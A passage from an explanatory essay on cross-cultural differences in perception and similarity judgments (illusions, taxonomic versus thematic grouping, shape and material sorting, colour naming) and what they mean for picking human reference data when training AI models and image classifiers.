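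The preprint suggests that exposure to right angles may shape what people see, an idea close to the carpentered-world hypothesis. The town result partly fits this idea, but people in towns also differ from villagers in schooling, work and exposure to pictures. Scientific American likewise cautions that the difference can't yet be attributed to the shapes of each group's buildings.

### The Café wall, curvature blindness and Gestalt shapes

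The team also tested effects that vision scientists had assumed to rely on universal mechanisms. In the Café wall illusion, rows of dark and light tiles are slightly offset from one another, and the straight, parallel lines between the rows appear to tilt. In curvature blindness, wavy lines all have the same shape, but some look like zigzags, depending on where along the wave each line changes from light to dark. The Gestalt shapes test amodal completion, in which people see a partly covered object as whole. For instance, when a square covers part of a disc, the disc seems to continue behind it.

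The groups differed on these as well. The team's wider preprint, *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, reports that rural Namibians often failed to see things that were obvious to UK and US participants. The reverse also happened. Most British and American participants missed the circles in the Coffer figure, for example. As with the old scores on the horizontal-vertical illusion, poor eyesight or boredom can't easily explain differences in both directions.

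These results still deserve less weight than the Coffer result because Kroupin and colleagues presented them at a 2025 cognitive science conference in a one-page abstract without percentages, sample sizes or separate results for each figure. The Coffer study was still a preprint when news outlets covered it in June 2025, and neither study seems to have since been published in a journal or independently replicated.

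They reply to Amir and Firestone that these differences justify a major research programme on culture and vision. This is a more modest claim than saying that culture creates the illusions. The wider preprint describes the question of what is universal in human vision as wide open.

### Different methods, attention and mixtures

The groups are difficult to compare partly because they saw the figures under different conditions. Bremner and colleagues used the same computer program throughout, but they tested villagers in a tent with a translator, British children at school and British adults at a university. In the newer comparisons, too, researchers presented the figures differently to the Namibians than to the British and American participants. The size of a picture, the time people spend on it and their familiarity with visual puzzles could all affect their answers.

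Such things seem unlikely to reduce the share of people who see only rectangles from 81 per cent to less than 2 per cent. They could more easily affect how many people find a second shape, since this depends on how long someone keeps looking after giving an answer that already seems complete.

Translation and coding can also affect the results. According to blue News, one villager saw circles but said she recognised "houses", presumably because the houses she knew were round. A researcher who heard only "houses" might have recorded that she saw rectangles.

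The Coffer result may also reflect attention, where Amir expects culture to matter more. This seems a fair reading for people who reported both shapes, because the order shows only which shape they noticed first. But we can't tell from the answers whether people who reported only one shape couldn't see the other or just stopped looking. A researcher could find out by tracing one of the circles for an American who had missed them, or one of the rectangles for a villager who had missed those, and asking again with the tracing removed. If most people then saw the second shape easily, the groups would differ mainly in what they notice unprompted.

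The low average Ebbinghaus score among village adults doesn't come from a mixture of a few people at the British average and many with no illusion at all. Such a mixture could produce the same mean, but its standard deviation would be about 20 points. The actual standard deviation was 10.3, and some of that must be chance, since each score came from only 40 trials.

A milder mixture is still possible. For example, half of the villagers could have had an illusion score of about 20 and the others almost none. Among the 9- to 10-year-old villagers, the average was 7.0 and the standard deviation was 18.4, so some children may well have had a strong illusion while others had none. The Coffer results largely avoid this problem because the team reports them as shares of people. About half of the villagers saw only circles, and about half saw both shapes.

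### When the village answers are more accurate

Suppose a model has to say which of two circles is larger. The first is 19 mm across and surrounded by small circles, while the second is 19.66 mm across and surrounded by large ones. Going by the averages that de Fockert and colleagues found, English participants would tend to choose the first, and Himba participants would tend to choose the second, correctly. A model that measured the circles accurately would therefore lose points when compared with an English human reference and gain them when compared with a Himba one.

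Some of the team's other figures would raise the same issue. A person who sees the lines in the Café wall as parallel, or all the lines in the curvature figure as wavy, is describing the drawing correctly. If villagers do so more often than British and American participants, a model trained to match the British and American answers would learn to give wrong answers. Both answers to the Coffer figure, however, are correct, so a model trained only on first answers would learn one group's preference without losing accuracy.

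A model may also be biased toward urban perception before anyone trains it on human judgments. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* lists machine training datasets, city-dwellers, and animals in cages and aquaria among the research subjects exposed mostly to carpentered surroundings. This is only a plausible concern so far, because the team's evidence comes from people and does not show that a network trained on village scenes would detect more circles.

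A model should sometimes copy a human error. A designer who wants to predict how British readers will misjudge the circles in a chart needs a model that makes the same errors, but those errors would be a fault in a model used to measure cells in microscope images. Sensitivity to surroundings can also help people judge size. In a few trials, Bremner and colleagues reversed the grey circles so that they exaggerated the true difference between the orange ones. Older British participants gave the right answer almost every time in these trials, even when the orange circles differed by only 2 per cent.

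## Grouping by category or by relationship in the United States, China and Vietnam

Measurement can settle which of two circles is larger, but not whether a cow goes better with a chicken or with grass. A taxonomic match groups things of the same kind, such as the cow and the chicken. A thematic match groups things that go together in the world, such as the cow and the grass it eats. Psychologists have used triads like this since the 1970s to compare Americans with Chinese people, and have often found that the Chinese make more thematic matches.

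These triads matter for similarity data because they have the same form as odd-one-out trials. Someone who pairs the cow with the chicken leaves out the grass, so a habit of matching by kind would also show up in odd-one-out answers.

Both answers are valid. *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming* (2026) describes people's knowledge of meanings as having both a taxonomic structure, which links a car to a truck, and a thematic one, which links a car to petrol. Most adults know that cows are animals and that cows eat grass. Their choice shows which fact they gave more weight to, so a designer can't justify preferring one group's answers as more accurate.

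### Children in 1972 and bilingual students in 2004

In 1972 L.-H. Chiu showed American and Chinese children sets of three pictures and asked which two were alike or went together. One set showed a man, a woman and a child. *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, 2004) reports that the Chinese children tended to group the pictures by relationship, for example because a mother takes care of a child. The American children tended to group them by shared features or category, for example because the man and the woman are both adults.

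When each group takes a test in its own language, the language could cause the difference between them. Ji and her co-authors tried to separate the effects of language and culture by testing Chinese students who also spoke English. Their first study had 43 European Americans and 131 Chinese students at the University of Michigan, and another 119 Chinese students at Beijing University. The researchers randomly assigned the Chinese students to take the test in Chinese or English.

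Each student saw 10 test sets of three words, such as monkey, panda and banana, mixed with 10 filler sets. They picked the two most closely related words from each set and explained why. Each student's score was the number of pairs based on a relationship minus the number based on a category, so it could range from −10 to 10.

The European Americans clearly preferred to match by category, and none of the Chinese groups did. Among students who all took the test in English in Michigan, European Americans still matched by category significantly more than students from Mainland China and Taiwan, and more than students from Hong Kong and Singapore. The language and place of the test therefore can't explain the whole difference.

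For some of the Chinese students, however, the language made a large difference:

| Chinese students | Average score in Chinese | Average score in English |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland, in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| Mainland, in Michigan | 4.64 | −0.50 |
| Hong Kong, in Michigan | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Singapore, in Michigan | 1.38 | −0.38 |

The drop of about five points among Mainland students in Michigan is based on only 25 people, and another passage of the paper gives their English score as −0.73. The Beijing students, however, also made significantly fewer relational pairs in English. The differences for Hong Kong and Singapore were not significant.

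Ji and colleagues suggest that this depends on how people learn English. Children in Hong Kong typically start at around three and grow up using both languages, while Mainland students usually start after elementary school and seldom use English outside class. Mainland students may therefore associate each language with different habits of thought. The structure of Chinese is an unlikely cause, because the language students were tested in should then have mattered for those from Hong Kong and Singapore too. Proficiency is also an unlikely cause, because English test scores had almost no correlation with how the students grouped the words (r = 0.04).

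One weakness is that the word sets made relational answers more likely by chance. The 10 sets allowed 30 pairs, and the researchers counted 14 as relational and 11 as categorical. Someone who chose at random would therefore score about 1 on average, not 0. This can't explain a difference between groups that saw the same words, but the Hong Kong students' 1.31 is close to what guessing would produce.

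The second study fixed the problem by using sets with exactly one relational and one categorical pair, such as carrot, rabbit and eggplant. In it, 59 students in Hong Kong and 57 in Beijing took the test in both languages, about two weeks apart. The Hong Kong students preferred relationships in both languages, and only the Beijing students' answers changed with the language. No Americans took part, so the study is better evidence about language than about the difference between the United States and China.

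Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) report in *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples* that they replicated that gap in a preregistered online experiment with 3,535 people. An average difference now seems fairly well established, at least for word triads, but its explanation is much less certain.

### The claim about holistic and analytic thinking

Richard Nisbett and his collaborators treat the triad result as one sign of a broader difference. They argue that Westerners tend to think analytically, focusing on an object and its properties to place it in a category, while East Asians tend to think holistically, attending more to context and to the relationships between things. *The Origin of Cultural Differences in Cognition* (Varnum, Grossmann and colleagues, 2010) links this difference to social life. It suggests that people learn to consider objects separately in societies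 where they see themselves as independent, and to look for connections in societies where they see themselves as bound up with others.

Other tasks seemed to show the same pattern. When people judged whether a rod inside a frame was vertical, the frame's position influenced East Asians more than European Americans. After watching animated fish, Japanese participants recalled more about the background than Americans did.

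If a single style explained all these differences, someone choosing a human reference could measure it once and predict how a population would judge many kinds of item. The Himba results on the Ebbinghaus illusion fit the theory poorly, since people in an interdependent society were less affected by the surrounding circles. Attempts to replicate the East–West comparisons have also had mixed results.

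*Cognitive diversity in context* (Carstensen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michael Frank's team found robust differences in the predicted direction on only 5 of the 12 tasks in the comparison that included the Ebbinghaus illusion. In a further study of 225 children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children mentioned the background of a picture first slightly more often than American children, as the theory predicts. But when working out what made a machine play music, similar shares of children in China (41 per cent) and the United States (38 per cent) chose a relationship between blocks over matching blocks. Chinese children were more likely than American children to choose the sticker with the unusual colour, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

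*A Preregistered Examination of Three Visual Cognition Tasks* likewise found little evidence of consistent differences between American and Asian students, although all of them were living in the United States. *Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders*, which compared people from Czechia, Taiwan, Ghana and two parts of Turkey, describes the original theory as limited but still viable. The triad result may well be real even if the theory built around it is too broad.

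### Vietnam between the United States and China

Vietnam borders China and has a long history of Chinese cultural influence, so on the usual account its people should answer more like the Chinese than like Americans. Le, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-examining cross-cultural similarity judgments using language statistics*, tested this with 105 triads. In each, people saw a cue word, such as "cow", and chose which of two other words was more closely related to it. The test also included 105 filler triads, such as "bird" with "lizard" and "toad", to hide its purpose.

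The final samples had 119 people in the United States, 149 in China and 110 in Vietnam, mostly young, well-educated adults. They chose the thematic match in 56, 65 and 60 per cent of the triads, respectively. The difference between the United States and China was significant, replicating the earlier result. Vietnam did not differ significantly from either country, so its result is best read as giving no clear support to the idea of one East Asian style. The study doesn't show that Vietnamese people fall exactly halfway between the other two groups.

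The Vietnamese result is also less certain because 62 of the 199 people recruited there failed three or more of the 10 attention checks. The original plan was to exclude anyone who failed even one, but this would have left only 57 people in Vietnam, so Le and colleagues relaxed the rule. Both rules gave broadly similar results. Le and colleagues suspect that some of the people they excluded were just unfamiliar with attention checks. Odd answers caused similar trouble in the old Müller-Lyer data.

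Americans also chose the thematic match more often than not, so in this test they were "taxonomic" only in comparison with the Chinese. Ji's European Americans had grouped by category more often than by relationship. The two studies used different items and formats, which may explain the difference.

On average, Chinese participants made about 68 thematic matches out of 105 and Americans about 59, a difference of nine percentage points. Individual scores varied widely in both countries. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would make more thematic matches than a randomly chosen American about two times in three, so nationality would be a poor guide to how a person answered.

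### Can the statistics of language explain the difference?

Le and colleagues propose that people in different countries may judge likeness in the same way but draw on different experience. Someone who has often seen, heard or read about cows and grass together might find them more closely related without generally preferring thematic matches. The researchers could not record everything people had experienced, so they used written language as a rough substitute.

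They took word vectors from fastText, a program that learns from which words occur near one another. It had separate versions for English, Mandarin and Vietnamese, trained on web pages and Wikipedia. For each triad, the researchers calculated the cosine distance between the cue and each option, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. They then used the formula:

predicted thematic share = taxonomic distance / (taxonomic distance + thematic distance)

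In the example, cow and chicken are 0.3 apart, and cow and grass are 0.7 apart. The formula predicts that 30 per cent of people will choose the grass (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7)).

When the researchers used vectors from all three languages together to predict the answers, English vectors best predicted American answers and Mandarin vectors best predicted Chinese ones. For Vietnam, the Mandarin vectors had a somewhat stronger effect than the Vietnamese ones. In every country, adding the other two languages to the country's own improved the predictions.

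These results are compatible with Le and colleagues' explanation, but the causation could also run the other way. People who tend to notice relationships may write more about what cows eat, and the vectors would then reflect their habit instead of causing it. Le and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the vectors predicted the filler triads about as well, even though those triads offered no choice between a taxonomic and a thematic match. That suggests the vectors track similarity in general, but it doesn't show that language statistics produce the nine-point gap.

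The bilingual study doesn't rule out this explanation either. Ji and her co-authors held the language of the test constant, but a Beijing student tested in English still has a lifetime of reading and hearing Chinese. If word statistics do matter, a language model could pick up one population's associations from text before anyone trains it on human judgments.

### Words instead of pictures

Chiu used pictures, while Ji and Le used words, and this difference may affect the answers. In *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues (2022) gave the same 84 triads to 70 people from the United States and 88 from Italy. Each person saw half of the triads as pictures and half as words.

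The Italians made more taxonomic matches when they saw words, but the result is borderline. The estimated effect was −0.516, where a negative number means fewer thematic matches with words, and its 95 per cent interval, from −1.037 to 0.004, just includes zero. The Americans showed no reliable effect, though the data were too weak to establish that the format made no difference. So there is some evidence that words lead people to match by category, but it comes from only one of the two populations.

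This may be because words bring to mind what people know about categories, while pictures remind them of scenes in which the objects occur together. Differences in format complicate comparisons between studies. Psychologists have long believed that children shift from thematic to taxonomic matching as they grow up, but they have usually tested children with pictures and adults with words. A comparison between cultures could go wrong in the same way if one team used photographs of objects and another used the objects' names. Even using one format everywhere may not be enough, because the format could affect one population more than another.

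The Americans made significantly fewer thematic matches than the Italians, although both groups preferred thematic matches overall. An East-West division doesn't explain this difference between two Western countries, but Nisbett and his collaborators had already described Americans as more analytic than western Europeans.

People's answers also depended heavily on which triad they saw. The same person often chose the thematic match in one triad and the taxonomic match in the next, but people largely agreed on which triads suited which answer. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between participants about the triads was 0.92 to 0.96, while the consistency of each person's answers across triads was only 0.29 to 0.37. Most people evidently don't apply one rule to every triad, so a dataset's balance of thematic and taxonomic answers depends heavily on which objects it includes.

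### Rice and wheat regions within China

Differences within a country can also be substantial. In *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice versus wheat agriculture*, Talhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2014) tested 1,162 Han Chinese students at six sites. The test had eight triads, such as train, bus and tracks, mixed with 12 fillers, and the score was the percentage of relational pairings (Scientific American, *Does Rice Farming Lead to Collectivist Thinking?*). Students from the rice-growing south made more relational pairings than students from the wheat-growing north.

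Talhelm thinks the difference arose because rice farming made people depend more on one another. Paddy rice needs irrigation and about twice as much labour as wheat, and the habits formed by that work could survive among descendants who have never farmed. North and south also differ in many other ways, including climate, so the researchers compared people from neighbouring counties along the border between rice and wheat and found differences just as large. Modernization and rates of infectious disease did not fit the pattern.

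A later study addresses the possibility that different kinds of people settled in rice and wheat areas. *What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat* describes how it tested farmers who grew one crop or the other depending on where the state had sent them. When shown triads such as cat, carrot and rabbit, the rice farmers were more likely to group things by relationship, according to PsyPost's *A fascinating theory about the cultural influence of rice farming*. This makes it more plausible that farming, or life in a farming community, plays a causal role, but it doesn't establish that rice explains the difference between China and the United States.

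Italians also differ by region. In the study by Carstensen and colleagues, people who grew up in the south made more thematic matches than those from the north, which agrees with earlier findings from Italian schools. The answers in a human reference labelled "Chinese" or "Italian" could therefore depend on where in the country the judges grew up. For Mainland students who speak English, they could also depend on the language of the instructions.

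### A difference between groups without a consistent personal style

The most serious problem for the broad theory comes from *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (Na, Grossmann and colleagues, 2010), which Nisbett co-wrote. The team gave people 10 measures of social orientation and 10 of analytic or holistic thinking. The measures distinguished between groups, but within a group the correlations between them were negligible. A person who was holistic on one cognitive task was not generally holistic on the others.

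Two groups can differ on two tasks even if people's responses to the tasks are unrelated within each group. Suppose 60 per cent of one group usually choose thematic matches and 60 per cent usually describe the background of a picture first, while both figures are 40 per cent in another group. If the two habits are independent within each group, 36 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second will have both, and a person's triad answers won't help predict how they will describe a picture compared with others in their group.

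Noisy tests could hide some real connections between tasks. Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023) report in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests* that the internal consistency of the tasks in Na's study ranged from 0.24 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. If two tasks each had a reliability of 0.5, a perfect underlying connection would appear as a correlation of only 0.5. That is still substantial, so noise probably explains only part of the missing correlations, unless most of the tasks were at the bottom of the range.

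Lacko and colleagues also object that triad tasks have no standard form. Researchers often choose their own items and judge the test valid if it produces the cultural difference they expected. Carstensen and colleagues similarly count the difference between northern and southern Italy as validation of their new triads. If a test was chosen because it separates two groups, its results are weak evidence that the groups differ in some general style of thought.

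Na and colleagues conclude that a measure can distinguish groups without being a valid measure of individuals. For similarity data, this means that a difference between groups on the cow triad can't replace measuring how the same people judge colours, materials or faces. A designer also can't label one judge "holistic" from a few triads and then use that label to predict the person's other answers.

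### Applying the triad results to odd-one-out data

The percentages don't transfer directly to an odd-one-out dataset, even one that includes a cow, a chicken and some grass. Le and Carstensen fixed the cow as the cue, so participants couldn't pair the chicken with the grass, as they could in an odd-one-out trial. Most of the collections also contain triads designed to offer a choice between a taxonomic match and a thematic one, whereas three objects drawn at random often offer neither.

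The question also differs. Ji, Le and Carstensen asked which things were most closely "related", and a cow is related to the grass it eats. The odd-one-out task asks about likeness, which may favour pairing the cow with the chicken, since a cow looks and behaves more like a chicken than like grass. Le and colleagues used the same Mandarin word for "related" as Ji. If that word suggests a connection more strongly than the English one does, the wording could account for part of their nine-point gap. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole cultural difference, given Ji's comparison of people who all took the test in English. But that comparison does not show how large the gap would be if Americans and Chinese people saw photographs and had to remove the one least like the other two.

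## Sorting objects by shape, material and colour across languages

Even when people only judge how alike objects are, they have to decide which properties count. A plastic comb matches a wooden comb in shape and a plastic cup in material. Speakers of different languages sometimes choose different matches, and some researchers think the grammar of their languages is the reason. This matters for AI because engineers have treated a preference for shape as the human standard for image classifiers, the programs that name what is in a picture.

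### Combs and candles in Yucatec Maya

John Lucy based his prediction on how languages count things. An English noun such as "candle" already refers to one countable object, so a speaker can say "two candles". In Yucatec Maya, an Indigenous language of Mexico, the corresponding word, *kib'*, means something closer to "wax". To count candles, a speaker has to add a numeral classifier, a form that goes with the number and supplies a unit, so "one candle" is roughly "one long thin wax". English needs such a unit only for some nouns, such as "dirt" in "two clumps of dirt".

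In *Interaction of Language Type and Referent Type in the Development of Nonverbal Classification Preferences*, Lucy and Gaskins (2003) reasoned that English nouns for objects draw attention to shape, while Yucatec nouns draw attention to material, so speakers of the two languages should sort stable objects differently. They should sort things like toothpaste or shaving cream similarly, because the nouns for these don't specify a unit in either language.

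The researchers showed people a plastic comb with a handle and asked whether it was more like a wooden comb with a handle or a plastic comb without one. Other sets used other familiar objects, and a second test used creams, powders, beads and similar materials arranged into shapes. (Instant coffee and shaving cream were hard to keep in shape in a house open to humidity and breezes.) Each group had 12 people, and these are the percentages of choices that went by material:

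| Age | Stable objects, English | Stable objects, Yucatec | Malleable materials, English | Malleable materials, Yucatec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 12 | 42 | 46 |
| 9 | 18 | 42 | 43 | 50 |
| Adults | 23 | 61 | 34 | 53 |

The adults' answers about stable objects fit the prediction well. The evidence that the two groups agree about malleable materials is weaker. The 19-point gap between them was not statistically reliable, but with only 12 people per group and six sets of materials, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. English-speaking adults still preferred shape for these materials, although Lucy and Gaskins had predicted only that they would choose material more often than they did for stable objects.

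The children's results are the main argument that language causes the difference. Seven-year-olds already spoke languages with different grammars but sorted the stable objects the same way, so the difference in language came before the difference in sorting. This makes it less likely that a way of sorting shaped the grammar. It doesn't rule out other influences that build up between ages 7 and 9, such as schooling or practical work with wood, cloth and plastic.

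An object's function also affected the adults' choices. The figures for stable objects come from sets in which all three objects had the same function or each had a different one. When function coincided with shape or material, adults in both groups tended to change their answers. In everyday life, things with the same shape often have the same function, so we can't assume that Yucatec speakers would choose material 61 per cent of the time with ordinary photographs.

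### Lemon juicers and cork pyramids in Japanese

Japanese also counts with classifiers and rarely marks plurals. In *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, Imai and Gentner (1997) compared Japanese and English speakers at four ages, from early two-year-olds to adults. The researchers gave an unfamiliar item a made-up name, such as "dax", and asked which of two other items was also a dax, the one with the same shape or the one made of the same material.

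The study used three kinds of item. Complex objects were factory-made things with distinct functions, such as a porcelain lemon juicer. Simple objects were solid lumps with no separate parts, such as a cork pyramid or a kidney shape made of orange wax. Substances were materials such as sand or hair gel, arranged in distinctive shapes. Both language groups distinguished complex objects from substances at every age. They differed mainly on the simple objects. English speakers extended a simple object's name to other things of the same shape, Japanese adults extended it to things of the same material, and Japanese children did each about equally often.

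This experiment was about naming, since people were deciding what a new word meant. Imai and Mazuka (2007), in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*, used the same items but left out the name and said only "Show me what's the same as this". They tested 15 adults from each language group. The table gives the percentage of choices that went by shape:

| Items | English-speaking adults | Japanese-speaking adults |
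|---|---|---|
| Complex objects | 95 | 80 |
| Simple objects | 73 | 27 |
| Substances | 50 | 17 |

The difference therefore extended beyond naming, at least in adults. It was large for simple objects, about 1.35 times the typical spread within the groups, although each person saw only four sets of each kind. For complex objects, Japanese speakers also clearly preferred shape, and the language groups did not differ significantly.

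Individuals varied a good deal around these averages. If every Japanese adult had the same 27 per cent chance of choosing shape, their scores over four trials would have a standard deviation of about 22 points. The actual figure was 35, so some of them probably preferred shape while others almost always chose material.

Lucy and Gaskins cite Japanese results as support from a very different culture, which is a reasonable argument against a purely local explanation of the Yucatec answers. But the adult percentages they cite are within about a point of Imai and Mazuka's. Both sets probably come from the same experiment, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

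Four-year-olds who heard no name for an item did not sort like adults, and the English-speaking children among them chose at chance level for all three kinds of item. In a follow-up with 28 Japanese four-year-olds, Imai and Mazuka let the children pick as many matches as they liked. Those who heard no name chose both the shape match and the material match in about 32 per cent of trials, compared with 4 per cent for those who heard one. A task that allows only one answer, such as the odd-one-out task, would have recorded each of those double choices as a preference for either shape or material.

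### Does grammar change how people see objects?

*Words as Windows to Thought* (Barner, Li and Snedeker, 2010) argues that an English-speaking child and a Japanese-speaking child could see an object in exactly the same way and still extend a new word for it to different things. On this account, an English-speaking child who hears "Look at the blicket" can guess that "blicket" is a countable noun, because most English nouns are. Countable nouns refer to individual things, so the child looks for another thing of the same shape. A Japanese-speaking child doesn't get this clue and has to rely on the object itself.

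Two results support this account. When speakers of English, Japanese and Mandarin rated whether novel items were objects on a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings did not differ. When researchers randomly assigned Mandarin-English bilinguals to a naming task in one of their languages, those tested in English extended words by shape more often. The language of the test mattered as well as the languages a person had learned, as with the Beijing students who grouped words differently in Chinese and English.

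In a further experiment, Imai and Mazuka gave English-speaking adults a made-up noun for each item, with grammar that marked it as countable or uncountable. For simple objects, the adults chose shape 79 per cent of the time with a countable noun and 15 per cent with an uncountable one. This 64-point difference within one language is larger than the 46-point gap between English and Japanese speakers who heard no noun. Anyone collecting human judgments of such items could therefore change the results more by rewording the question than by recruiting in another country.

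The argument from word statistics fits naming tasks best, but it doesn't directly explain why adults who heard no noun also differed. Lee and Papafragou (2026), in *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically*, cite evidence that such differences appear when people silently use words from their own language to sort the items, and disappear when they can't. The difference would then be real but depend on people using language during the task.

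Lee and Papafragou's own experiments concern the more basic distinction between objects and substances. An object such as a vase has parts in a fixed arrangement, while a lump of clay does not. English speakers are more likely to notice when someone rearranges a picture of the vase than a picture of the clay. The new study compared English and Mandarin speakers and found that both groups relied on the same principles. The Mandarin speakers also knew some English, and many lived abroad, but neither their proficiency in English nor their time abroad affected the results.

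This is compatible with Imai and Mazuka's conclusion that people everywhere distinguish objects from substances, and that language affects how they treat cases in between. A cork pyramid, for example, can reasonably count as a pyramid or as a piece of cork.

### Classifiers and everyday objects

A classifier can also group nouns together. The Mandarin classifier *tiao* goes with many long, thin things, such as snakes and rivers, but also with boats. If sharing a classifier makes things seem more alike, Mandarin speakers should see these things as more similar than speakers of languages without classifiers do.

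In *Classifier Categories Reflect But Do Not Affect Conceptual Organization*, Speed, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with Mandarin and Dutch speakers. In the first of four studies, 25 Mandarin speakers and 24 Dutch speakers saw a drawing of an object and rated its similarity to four others, one of which shared its Mandarin classifier. The researchers had avoided pairs that were related in meaning or looked alike. Both groups still rated the object with the shared classifier as the most similar, and did so again in two further studies that replaced some or all of the pictures with words. The Dutch speakers couldn't have learned this from classifiers, so the classifiers probably reflect similarities that people notice anyway.

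Earlier studies had found that Mandarin speakers rate pairs of objects that share a classifier as more alike than other pairs, but most of these studies presented the objects as words, which may bring the classifier to mind. German speakers showed the same tendency, but more weakly. Saalbach and Imai, in *Scope of Linguistic Influence*, found some effects of language and culture across several tasks, but these were tiny compared with the effects of taxonomic and thematic relations in both groups.

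A broader comparison at the University of Minnesota likewise found more agreement than difference. Sixteen speakers each of English, Japanese, Mandarin and Hmong rated how alike the objects were in all 741 pairs of 39 drawings, which included a robin and a shovel. All four groups broadly separated natural things from artefacts and formed similar smaller categories, such as vehicles. Hmong speakers rated people and animals as less alike than Japanese speakers did, even though Hmong uses one classifier for both and Japanese uses different ones. However, all the participants took the test in English and studied at the same American university, which could have reduced any differences between the groups.

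Narrower tests have found larger effects, though not always in the direction Lucy's work might suggest. When shown a snake and asked whether a rope or a frog is more like it, Mandarin speakers choose the rope more often than English speakers do. Speakers of Mandarin, a classifier language, rely more on shape here because the alternative is an animal, not something of the same material. Describing a population's shape preference without naming the alternative to shape is therefore misleading.

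### Shape as a target for image classifiers

The best-known engineering test compares the use of shape and surface texture in recognising objects. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues had people and networks classify pictures in which the two conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22 per cent for a standard network trained on ImageNet.

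The researchers then trained a network on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. Its share of shape answers rose to about 81 per cent, and it also became more accurate on many kinds of distorted images. Other engineers adopted the measure, and in 2023 a Google team reported 87 per cent for a network with 22 billion parameters and compared this with the human figure of 96 per cent.

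That human figure comes from a small laboratory sample. The whole 2019 project had 97 participants across nine experiments. A preference of 96 per cent is unlikely to disappear with more people of the same kind, but we can't know from these experiments whether people with other languages and surroundings would answer the same way.

The Yucatec and Japanese results are not evidence that they wouldn't, though. Texture is the visible pattern of a surface, while material is what a thing is made of, so a polished table and a rough log can share a material without sharing a texture. Grouping objects is also a different task from identifying them. A Yucatec speaker who puts two plastic combs together has not mistaken one object for another, and could presumably still name a cat by its outline. Moreover, image classifiers mostly have to recognise animals, vehicles and tools, which are more like lemon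 juicers than cork pyramids, and Japanese adults matched complex objects such as the juicers by shape 80 per cent of the time without hearing a name.

There is also some direct evidence that naming is similar across languages. *Making an Ontology* reports that children learning languages including Korean, Japanese, English and Spanish name rigid things by shape, non-solid substances by material, and depictions of animate things by both shape and texture. The last finding is a reason not to make shape the only target. People may follow shape when it conflicts with texture, but that doesn't mean they ignore texture when the two agree, which is the case in nearly every real photograph of an animal.

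An engineer who only wants a classifier to handle blurred or noisy pictures can justify training it on shape by its accuracy, without any claim about people. But if the same network also has to judge similarity, giving shape more weight could make it rate the snake as more similar to the rope, or the cork pyramid as more similar to the plastic one, and people disagree about these comparisons. We can't tell from a high score on the cat with elephant skin which of their answers the network should match.

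### Colour names, memory and speed

Researchers have mainly used colour to test the idea that language affects perception. Their results cover three things that are easily confused: which colours people give the same name, how well people remember a shade or judge its similarity to another, and how quickly they can tell two shades apart.

The strongest evidence for universals comes from colour naming. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 coloured chips. Paul Kay and Terry Regier reported in 2003 that the colour categories of different languages cluster around similar colours much more than they would by chance. Languages have different numbers of colour words and draw different boundaries between them, but they don't seem to divide colours arbitrarily.

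Lucy and Gaskins object to how researchers have compared colour vocabularies. The standard colour chips were developed for art and commerce, and the words people use for them may not form a single system in their language. Researchers have also ranked languages largely by how closely they match the researchers' own. This is a serious objection to the ranking, but a weaker one to the clustering, which Kay and Regier found by comparing the languages with one another.

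Debi Roberson, Jules Davidoff and colleagues found that speakers of different languages differ in how they remember and compare colours, as well as in how they name them. The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea have five basic colour words and don't mark the English boundary between green and blue. Their language has a boundary between *nol* and *wor*, which runs through colours that English speakers would mostly call green or yellow. In memory tests, English speakers were better at telling a shade they had seen from a new one when the green-blue boundary separated the two, and Berinmo speakers were better when the *nol*-*wor* boundary did. The same pattern appeared when people picked the two most similar of three shades. Later tests with the Himba, whose language also has five basic colour words, again found effects at the boundaries of the speakers' own language.

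Colour names could produce these results without changing how the shades look. Someone who remembers "blue" can reject a green chip later, even after forgetting the exact shade. When choosing between three similar shades, people can use a shared name to make a close decision. Attempts to repeat the memory results have also had mixed success. Oliver Wright, Ian Davies and Anna Franklin concluded in 2015 that such effects on colour memory were not reliable.

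Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). In the 2007 Russian blues experiment, Jonathan Winawer and colleagues showed people three blue squares and asked which of the bottom two was identical to the one on top. All three squares stayed in view, which reduced the role of memory. Russian speakers answered faster when the wrong square belonged to the other Russian category, while English speakers did not. The difference was a fraction of a second, and it doesn't mean that English speakers couldn't tell the blues apart.

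The advantage also disappeared when the Russian speakers had to rehearse a string of digits silently, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. Rehearsing digits makes it harder to use language for another task, so colour words were probably affecting the decision as people made it. If years of speaking Russian had permanently changed how the blues looked, rehearsing digits should have made little difference.

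Gleitman and Papafragou (2013) reach a similar conclusion in *Relations between language and thought*, which reviews research on colour, objects, space, motion and number. They find that language has significant effects while people are processing information but does not alter the underlying concepts. Barner and colleagues also accept that colour categories affect people differently in tasks that engage language, but they hold that all humans perceive colour in the same continuous space.

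Russian speakers use separate words for two blues that English speakers usually put under one word, and a model trained on Russian colour names could place those shades further apart than either group sees them. Similarly, if a language model gives different answers about colours in two languages, the difference may reflect how speakers name colours rather than how they see them. If a designer wants a model to match how different two shades look, people's judgments of small differences between shades shown side by side, without names, would be a better guide than colour words.

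## Who supplied the judgments in the THINGS dataset

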